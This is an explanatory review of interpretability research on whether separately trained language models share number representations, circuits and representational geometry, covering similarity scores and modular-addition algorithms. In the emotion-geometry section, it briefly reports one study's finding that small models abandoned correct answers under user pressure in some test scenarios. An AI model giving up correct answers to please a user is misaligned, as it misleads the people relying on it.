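# Shared Circuit Motifs and Representational Geometry Across Language Models

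## What it would mean for two models to share a mechanism

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside such a network to work out the procedure it uses to make predictions. They usually study one model at a time. Training a second model, even with the same design and the same text, produces different numbers, so a finding about one model doesn't show whether the same mechanism exists in others.

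Whole numbers make a good test case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B all represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, share a position. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older methods that only assign vectors to words.

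The shared periods alone cannot show whether these models use the same mechanism. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in a table of how often each number occurs in the training text, so the periods can appear without any computation by a model.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or numerals; Llama-3.1-8B treats every whole number from 0 to 999 as a single token. It then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Kantamneni and Tegmark write the step at layer *l* as

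h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the vector at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP adds. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP transforms the vector at one position and consists of many neurons, each of which responds to some weighted combination of the vector's entries and adds its own fixed pattern back. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

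A vector with 4,096 entries is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the activation space. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, proposed that directions in this space correspond to features, the properties of an input that a network represents. On this view, the further a point lies along a feature's direction, the more strongly that property is present. Some quantities need more than one direction. For example, a Fourier feature is a pair of directions, where activations vary along one as the cosine of a quantity and along the other as its sine, both with the same fixed period.

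A set of directions spans a subspace, such as a line or a plane. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel in which layers can pass different messages through different subspaces without interference. A circuit is the set of model components and connections that carries out a given task. A motif is a representation or circuit pattern that appears in more than one model or task.

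### Looking inside: PCA, probes and patching

Researchers can't plot points in 4,096 dimensions directly, so they often start with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. For example, if the twelve vectors that a model produces for the names of the months lie near a circle and differ little in other ways, a plot of the first two components shows the circle. However, PCA picks out large variation, and a model may well use small variation in its computations.

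A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one particular quantity out of a model's activations. A linear probe may use only weighted sums of the activation vector's entries. To look for parity, one could train a probe to classify 800 numbers as odd or even from their vectors, then test it on 200 others. High accuracy means that the information is there in an easily readable form, but the model may still make poor use of it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), extra training on number properties made the last digit of a sum easy to read from a small Llama model's activations, but the model's accuracy still dropped sharply on longer numbers.

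Activation patching intervenes on the model itself. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. With a clean prompt "3+5=" and a corrupted prompt "4+5=", the steps are:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but swap in one stored activation, for instance the residual stream at the position of the first number.

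If the logit for "8" rises in the third run, the swapped vector carries information about the first number, and the rest of the model uses that information. The reverse swap, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the model depends on that information. Researchers disagree about how much a successful swap proves.

### How a ring and a helix hold a value

Number the months from 1 for January to 12 for December. On a ring, month *m* has the coordinates

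x = cos(2πm/12), y = sin(2πm/12)

Each month lies 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before. January is at (0.87, 0.50), March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and December at (1, 0). December and January are as close together as June and July, which would be impossible if the months were equally spaced along a straight line. Moving forward by *k* months is a rotation by 30*k* degrees. For example, August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months brings it to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February. Inside a model, the circle lies in some plane of the activation space, so x and y are distances along two directions, and neither direction has to match any single entry of the activation vector.

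A ring of period 10 cannot tell 7 from 17. A helix, the shape of a screw thread, solves this with a straight direction alongside the circle. The generalized helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose has one straight direction and several circles. For a number *a* and periods T₁ to Tₖ, its coordinates are

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

and a fixed matrix C carries them into the residual stream, so that h(a) is approximately C·B(a). The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 give nine coordinates in all:

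| Part of the helix | 27 | 37 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.19, 0.98) |

The numbers 27 and 37 end in the same digit, so they share a point on each of the three small circles and differ only on the line and the period-100 circle. 27 and 28 are next to each other on the line but opposite each other on the period-2 circle, where whole numbers occupy only two points, one for odd and one for even. A model could represent numbers this way and still add them by a quite different method.

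### Why neurons do not line up

Suppose two models both contain such a helix. We cannot detect this by finding the neurons that carry it in one model and looking at the neurons with the same index in the other, even when the two models compute exactly the same function.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* why the numbering of components within a layer is arbitrary. They write a standard MLP as W₂·φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the entries of b₁, and reordering the columns of W₂ to match, leaves every output unchanged. Three neurons allow six equivalent orderings, and a real layer has thousands of neurons. The outputs of attention heads are added together, so their order within a layer is arbitrary too. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a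 researcher finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of the small model Pythia-14M keep track of noun phrases. If the model were retrained from different random starting weights, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do that job again.

The axes of the residual stream are also partly arbitrary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. How much freedom there is depends on the design. Many open models use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are left in place and all differ, the only rotations and reflections still allowed are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their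 signs. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights restores the full freedom. Even reordering and sign flips can ruin a comparison, because coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Sweeney scrambled models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in this way and tried to recover the order from their activations. A matching method that ignored sign flips got about half the coordinates right, and one that allowed for them got them all right.

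The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary, because some stand out in trained models even though in theory none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. This explanation gives no reason to expect the same coordinates to stand out in a different model.

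Much of the difference between separately trained models may be mere relabelling. Once Theus and colleagues had undone such relabellings, they could blend the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in error. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, on evidence from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m. In those models, the rotation that aligns the activations does not align the weights, because different weights in a component can produce the same output.

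Models of different sizes are also hard to match directly. The dimensions of a 768-dimensional residual stream can't be paired one-to-one with those of a 4,096-dimensional stream, and layer 18 of a 32-layer model has no fixed counterpart in a 12-layer model. Comparisons across models therefore tend to use representational geometry, the arrangement of a set of concepts as points in activation space, and similarity scores based on it. The distances and angles between these points can be computed at any width, and they don't change when the space is rotated or its dimensions are reordered or flipped in sign.

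### Four levels of sameness

"The same mechanism" can mean at least four things, and agreement on one of them does not guarantee agreement on the next.

Two models share a *behaviour* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They share a *geometry* if they arrange the same concepts in the same shape. They share an *algorithm* if they compute the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way. They share *components* if corresponding heads, MLPs and connections perform the same functions.

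In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built models that behave alike but differ internally. They wrote six solutions directly into transformer weights for the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and check the result, and two count to catch duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each solution, and all 600 models score at least 96% on the task. On a scale where values near 1 mean that two groups of models cannot be distinguished by their internal representations, the sorting solutions average 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting solutions. Because the models are hand-built, the result shows that models with similar behaviour can have different internal representations, but not how often training produces such differences.

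Small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock, can represent their inputs with the same geometry but use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions that researchers have described, the Clock and the Pizza. Both place the inputs *a* and *b* on a circle, with *p* points for addition modulo *p*. The Clock then adds the two angles, which gives the point [cos(2π(a+b)/p), sin(2π(a+b)/p)]. The Pizza averages the two input points, which gives a point that usually lies inside the circle.

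A large pretrained model shows a similar gap between representation and computation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a ring. To work out "six months after August", however, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The ring alone would suggest the wrong mechanism, because the model does not find the answer by moving around it.

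McCracken and colleagues also argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. I don't think this contradicts the claim that the two differ.

 A claim that two models share an algorithm simply has to state how finely it describes the steps.

An algorithm can also stay the same while the components vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automated search to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training text. The circuits differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in every model above the smallest, a core common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude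 that the different circuits carry out one computation, though they did not test for differences at single token positions or inside a component. If a search can return several circuits for one computation in one model, a mismatch between circuits in two models is weak evidence that the models work differently.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, divides the question differently, into five ways circuits in two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Most of these are finer versions of the component question, and they allow partial answers, since two heads may do the same job at different depths.

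### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separate networks will converge goes back at least to work on "convergent learning" in the 2010s, which found highly correlated neurons in different networks. Its best-known form is the universality hypothesis of Olah and colleagues (2020), which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. *Zoom In* presented this hypothesis as speculative, along with the claims that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits.

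Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves, and for places where fine texture meets coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, four image recognition networks with different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal and said a proper test would have to identify several features, show that the same features form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses would not be enough, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, researchers can catalogue features once and use the catalogue for each new model. If it is mostly false, they have to pick a few important models and start again whenever those change.

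Later work treats universality as a matter of degree. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) notes that the term covers several kinds of similarity at different levels of abstraction, and that matches range from exact equivalence to loose resemblance.

The phrase "across models and tasks" also joins two claims that need separate evidence. Recurrence across models means that separately trained networks develop the same mechanism, while reuse across tasks means that one network uses the same mechanism for several tasks. Feucht and colleagues found reuse: in Llama-3.1-8B, the same 28 neurons in one MLP help to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. This doesn't show whether Pythia or GPT-J does anything similar. The two claims also need different explanations. A single network can reuse a mechanism because all its tasks use the same weights, but separate networks share no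 weights, so something outside them must explain the match. For the periods of 2, 5 and 10, Fu and colleagues point to the training text and the way tokenizers split numbers.

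## Measuring whether two models arrange concepts in the same shape

Suppose two models read the same *n* words, and a researcher records one activation vector per word from each. The first model's vectors form a table X, with one row per word and one column per dimension. The second model's vectors form a table Y, with the words in the same order but possibly a different number of columns. Researchers usually begin by subtracting each column's average, so that both sets of points centre on zero. The rows of X and Y correspond, but the columns do not, so a useful score must stay the same when either table's columns are reordered or its points are rotated. The common scores differ in which other transformations leave them unchanged.

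### Four scores and what they ignore

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. It takes the distance *d* between every pair of words within each model and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j), over all pairs of words i and j

Twelve months give 66 pairs, and so 66 distances in each model. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either model's cloud of points leaves the score unchanged. Studies of language models often use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order, so their scores are also unaffected by any distortion that keeps the 66 distances in the same order.

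Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA more intuitively, as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, one for each model. Each vector is the model's table of similarities between every pair of items, centred and then flattened into one long list. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall size. Stretching a single direction changes it, and the directions with the most variance dominate the result.

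Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection W that best lays one cloud on the other:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖ subject to WᵀW = I

The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution, W = UVᵀ. If both clouds are scaled so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the sum of the singular values in Σ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. This score ignores rotation and overall size, as CKA does. The method also produces an explicit map, which RSA and CKA do not, and a researcher can fit this map on some words and test it on others.

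A fitted linear map drops the restriction to rotations. Its score is the share of the variance in X that weighted sums of Y's columns can reproduce:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

This score ignores any invertible linear change to Y, including stretching and shearing, so a circle and a narrow ellipse count as the same shape. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this invariance gives the same result for all representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. For example, a linear map from twelve month vectors with 4,096 entries each would usually fit twelve rows of random numbers perfectly. They also argue that scale is informative, because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their largest principal components. A score that ignores scale gives those components no more weight than the smallest ones.

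### A ring that the scores can miss

If four items lie on a ring at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the columns of X are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Each column has a squared length of 2 and their dot product is 0, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(2² + 2²) = √8.

Suppose a second model holds the same ring, rotated and scaled by *c*. Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 8c² and ‖YᵀY‖ is c²√8, so CKA is 8c² / (√8 × c²√8) = 1. A model that records only whether an item's position is odd or even has the single column (1, −1, 1, −1). Its dot product with each column of the ring is 0, so CKA is 0.

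The interesting case is a model that holds the exact ring and the parity code side by side, in three columns. The numerator is still 8, because parity contributes nothing to it. But the model's own columns have squared lengths 2, 2 and 4, which gives √(4 + 4 + 16) = √24 in the denominator. CKA falls to 8/√(8 × 24), or about 0.58. The other scores disagree about the same pair:

| Compared with the plain ring | RSA (Spearman, distances) | CKA | Procrustes | Linear map (R² for the ring) |
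|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, enlarged ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity only | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring plus parity | −1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1 |

RSA drops to −1 because adding parity to the plain ring reverses the order of the distances. Parity increases the distance between neighbours from 1.41 to 2.45, while opposite items stay 2 apart.

A whole-space score can therefore be low even when two models share a motif. It can also be high when they don't. For example, the model with both codes has a CKA of 0.82 with the parity-only model, which has no ring. The linear map does find the ring, but its perfect score on four items is not evidence of a shared ring, because three independent columns can reproduce any centred pattern on four items. Real activations also encode many other properties, such as a word's frequency and spelling. Testing for the ring itself requires finding the plane that contains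 it in each model and comparing the planes, ideally on items not used to choose them.

### What counts as a high score

Unrelated representations rarely score exactly 0. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, width and depth. For independent random vectors of widths d_X and d_Y, measured on n items, the expected squared size of the table XᵀY/(n − 1) is d_X·d_Y/(n − 1), and the chance level of CKA grows roughly with the ratio of width to n. Procrustes scores have the same problem. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons and two 32-layer models require 1,024, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations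 are no more alike.

The standard remedy is to shuffle the labels. One keeps X fixed and reorders the rows of Y at random, so that "dog" in one model might be paired with "Tuesday" in the other, and recomputes the score. Gröger and colleagues do this 200 times and take as their threshold τ the level that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

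where s is the observed score and s_max the highest possible one. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. If the reported figure is the best of many layer pairs, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once and the search for the best pair has to run again. The toy ring would fail this test, because 8 of the 24 possible orderings of four items merely turn or flip the square and leave every distance unchanged.

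Unbiased estimators address the width problem by changing how the score is calculated. Every item is highly similar to itself, so the two similarity tables share a strong diagonal regardless of their other entries. The estimators set the diagonal to zero and correct for the averages, so unrelated tables score about 0.

Shuffling only removes agreement that arises by chance, so two models that both group words by spelling will still score above any shuffled baseline. Researchers can replace trained layers with randomly re-initialised ones and measure again to find out how much of a match depends on what the layers have learned. For a high reference point, they can train the same model twice from different random seeds, which shows how closely two networks match when nothing else differs.

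### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These baselines changed how researchers read the claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that deep networks are converging on one representation. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. They proposed that the common endpoint is a statistical model of reality, and named it after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

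Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 images with matching text, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, and reduced the one for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. The chance level of this score for *n* items is k/(n − 1), about 1% in their setting, and does not depend on width. Distances did not match, even between close neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

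Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the disagreement by arranging the criteria for a match in a lattice, a partial order with demanding criteria at the top. The Platonic claim is about agreement at the top, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, near the bottom. Neighbour overlap can be high even when one model arranges concepts in a ring and the other doesn't. If one model places the twelve months on a ring and another places them on a straight line, the two nearest neighbours differ only for January and December, by one neighbour each, so the overlap is 11/12, or 92%.

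Other critics question what the models are supposed to converge on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that, without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers testing the hypothesis risk mistaking a spurious correlation for shared content. It suggests analysing how representations serve a task.

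Gröger and colleagues' calibrated trends are for pairs that match an image or video model with a text model. The trends don't show how closely two language models match, which is a less demanding comparison because both learn from text.

### How closely language models match

Murphy and Brostow (2026) made the most carefully controlled comparison, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to output that word, at that position or later, and they compared these directions instead of ordinary activations. Each direction is v = Jᵀu, where u is the vector the model uses to score the word at its output and J is the Jacobian averaged over many texts. The Jacobian records how much each entry of the final layer changes when an entry of the earlier layer changes.

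Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words, using an unbiased estimator of CKA for every pair of models from different families. Average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end of the network, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. When they re-initialised the layers and kept only each model's trained output vectors, it was still 0.57. Much of the match is therefore present in the output vectors alone, and the trained layers add about 0.21. Word co-occurrence alone doesn't explain this addition, because late-layer CKA was still 0.72 after they removed what co-occurrence statistics and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, could predict. Late-layer CKA also rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

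They then fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. When they used the mapped directions to change another model's output, the rotation achieved 92% of the best linear map's effect. Rescaling individual axes accounted for most of the remaining gap. Normalisation steps such as RMSNorm may partly explain why a rotation works so well. With these steps, a layer's weights can undo a rotation of the residual stream but not a stretch along one axis, so a model's function fixes the angles between its directions. But this applies to each model separately, so it does not explain why two models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models recover the same relations among concepts, and leave testing this to later work.

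A concept's vector also shifts when its context changes, and Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) asked whether models share these shifts in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, a word's sensory properties or a typical situation. They then subtracted each word's vector in the neutral prompt from its vector in the other prompts. The first principal component explains between 7% and 15% of the variance in these shifts, so no single direction accounts for them. Abstract words shift in more varied directions than concrete ones.

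One test for shared geometry needs no fitted map between the models. To predict how a held-out word shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers measured how similar its shift is to those of the training words in Qwen2.5-7B, then averaged the training words' shifts in Llama, weighted by those similarities. The predictions correlated with the true shifts in both size and direction, and shuffling the weights reduced this agreement to near zero. In a separate comparison of the words' positions, scrambling which words went with which contexts sharply reduced the match between models.

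Hu and colleagues also found that the closer a model's exam scores were to those of Qwen2.5-32B, the best performer, the more its shifts resembled Qwen2.5-32B's (r = 0.78). Model size predicted the resemblance less well. They acknowledge that capability and the quality of training data may be confounded. Some of the models are also not independent, since five of the others belong to the same Qwen2.5 family and three Ministral models were pruned and retrained from a larger Mistral model.

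*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that compares four transformers with Mamba, a state-space model without attention heads, on 200 short texts in ten categories. At first the models seemed to agree strongly on which categories are alike, with an RSA score of 0.91. The paper is unusually open about the weaknesses of this result. Much of the agreement came from source code and foreign-language text, which every model places far from everything else. Without those two categories the score was 0.81, but shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average, so the result was barely significant.

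Comparing individual texts worked better. RSA was about 0.65 at the final layer, against a shuffled average of 0, and a second set of 200 texts gave almost the same figure. Scores above 0.9 at the input layer mostly reflect shared words. Gabriel and colleagues then rotated all five models towards their common average, a method called generalised Procrustes analysis:

minimise Σₘ ‖XₘRₘ − G‖², with every Rₘ a rotation or reflection and G the average of the XₘRₘ

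The rotations were tested by taking a held-out text's vector from one model and checking whether its nearest neighbour among another model's vectors came from the same text. At the final layer, rotations succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 82% to 85% for linear maps fitted to each pair of models and 3% by chance. In the middle layers, linear maps did better, succeeding 56% to 67% of the time, compared with 26% to 40% for rotations. These layers may be a hard case for rotations, since in the four transformers two principal components hold at least 98% of the variance there.

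A second apparent finding, that a question's position in the shared space predicts whether Pythia will answer it correctly, also failed. The space separates arithmetic from factual questions, and Pythia got every arithmetic question wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right, so that separation could make position look predictive. Among the factual questions alone, position had no detectable relationship with correctness.

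Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied RSA to 21 emotion concepts, such as "afraid", "proud" and "calm". Jeong recorded each model's activations after short passages about each emotion, averaged them into one vector per emotion, and compared the 210 pairwise similarities between these vectors across models. For instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up correct answers under pressure from a user in 80% of test scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B in 20%, yet their emotion geometries correlated at 0.81. Models with similar geometry can therefore behave very differently, although the behaviour tested here was unrelated to emotions.

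In this study, the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated with every other model at only about 0.2. This may reflect a confound rather than a different arrangement of emotions. Gemma's vectors for unrelated sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so they all point in nearly the same direction, and small numerical errors can obscure the differences between them. Subtracting a constant from the similarity table or rescaling it doesn't help, because neither changes a correlation.

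Jeong also varied how the emotion vectors were obtained. Vectors from reading passages and vectors from writing stories correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. When both sets came from writing stories, but one was obtained at 8-bit precision and the other at 16-bit, the correlations were 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. So two measurements of the same model can agree less than measurements of two different models made in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes the more general point that a representation depends on both the model and the data it is given. Some of the agreement on emotions may come from the passages, which were the same for every model.

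### Same shape, different directions

Even a perfect score does not show where in the activation space the shape lies. Suppose one model puts the English months on a ring in dimensions 1 and 2, and the French months on an identical ring in dimensions 3 and 4. The CKA between the two sets is 1, but a probe that reads the month from dimensions 1 and 2 can identify "March" and not its French equivalent, "mars".

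Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, distinguish similarity (having the same shape) from alignment (using the same directions). They built pairs of artificial languages whose grammars share their upper, more abstract rules but differ in the lower ones, down to the vocabulary. This shared hierarchy was enough for small transformers trained on both languages to develop similar geometry for translated sentences, most strongly in the middle layers. Separate transformers that each saw only one language also developed similar geometry. To test alignment within a single model, the researchers trained a probe for an abstract grammatical variable on one language and applied it unchanged to the other. The probe did not transfer well if the training text never mixed the languages, however much data the model saw. When the text included mixed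 sentences, the probe transferred well, and the amount of training data needed was inversely proportional to how often mixing occurred.

Two separate models have no directions in common, so a researcher has to supply a map between them, and a map that fits well can hide real differences. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched models, some on English alone and some on English plus one other language. They aligned pairs of models with a Procrustes rotation fitted on 3,000 common English words. They then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fall along fixed contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lies nearer to red or to white. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only ones more than English-only models with different seeds differed from each other. The differences were small in the token embeddings, the vectors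 that enter the first layer, and largest on average in the middle layers.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes all treat the choice of axes as irrelevant. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes matter. Using 12 language models and 627 sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most correlated coordinate in another's, regardless of index. On held-out sentences, the matched pairs had an average correlation of 0.27. When they randomly rotated one model's axes before matching, which preserves every distance, the average fell to 0.25. This drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they could find scored far higher than the original axes, so most of what the models share does not line up with single coordinates.

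The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained Pythia models and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam training algorithm as one possible source, as Elhage and colleagues did for coordinates that stand out within a single model. Coordinates match across models in how they respond to sentences, not in their position in the vector. A rotation-invariant score is the same before and after the random rotation, so it cannot detect this part of the agreement.

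## Small networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is a simple, controlled test of universality. The task is to compute (a + b) mod n, the remainder when a + b is divided by n, so 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12. There are only n² possible questions (3,481 for n = 59), so researchers can check a network on every one. They can also train hundreds of small networks that differ only in the random seed or one design detail. Each number enters as a single symbol, which avoids the effects that tokenizers have on language models trained to add.

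These networks usually memorise the training examples first and get unseen ones right only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. By then, the vectors representing the numbers often lie on circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity across modular-addition studies, in both the embeddings and the output weights. The circles are surprising because the theory of neural collapse predicts that a classifier with 59 possible answers will spread them over 58 dimensions, not two. Researchers disagree about how the networks use the circles.

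### The Clock

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart transformers trained on addition mod 113 and concluded that they add angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock. It places each number on a circle:

E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k is the frequency, and consecutive numbers lie k places apart on the circle. The angle-addition identities then give the position of the sum:

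cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On a clock face, with n = 12 and k = 1, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle for 2. In coordinates, 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0), and the angle-addition identities give (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2.

To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each candidate c:

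logit(c) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

The right answer scores 1. In the example, 1 and 3 score 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

With n = 59 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score 0.994, so a little noise could change the result. Networks reduce this risk by adding the scores from several frequencies. For example, one network that Zhong and colleagues trained used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With frequency 17, the wrong answers closest to the right one on the circle differ from it by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 mod 59. Each of them scores 0.99 with that frequency, but −0.62 with frequency 3 and 0.19 with frequency 44. Its total under the Clock formula is 0.56, against 3 for the right answer.

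### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*. Attention can do this because it scales the vectors it copies by weights that depend on the input. Multiplication is harder for a layer of ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings, and found that it learned a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

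The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points:

(E(a) + E(b))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

On the clock face, 8 and 6 average to (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction 210°, which is half the sum of their angles. The numbers 0 and 2 average to (0.75, 0.43), in the direction 30°. These averages, and those of all other pairs that sum to 2, lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite pizza slices that contains the average.

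The network still has to treat the two ends of a line as the same answer. Doubling the angle does this, since 30° and 210° both become 60°. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t makes doubling possible with absolute values alone, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For an average at (x, y), one version computes

α = |x| − |y|, β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

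For 8 + 6 this gives (0.32, 0.61), a direction of about 63°. The nearest number is 2, at 60°. Trained networks use a more complicated approximation of the same kind.

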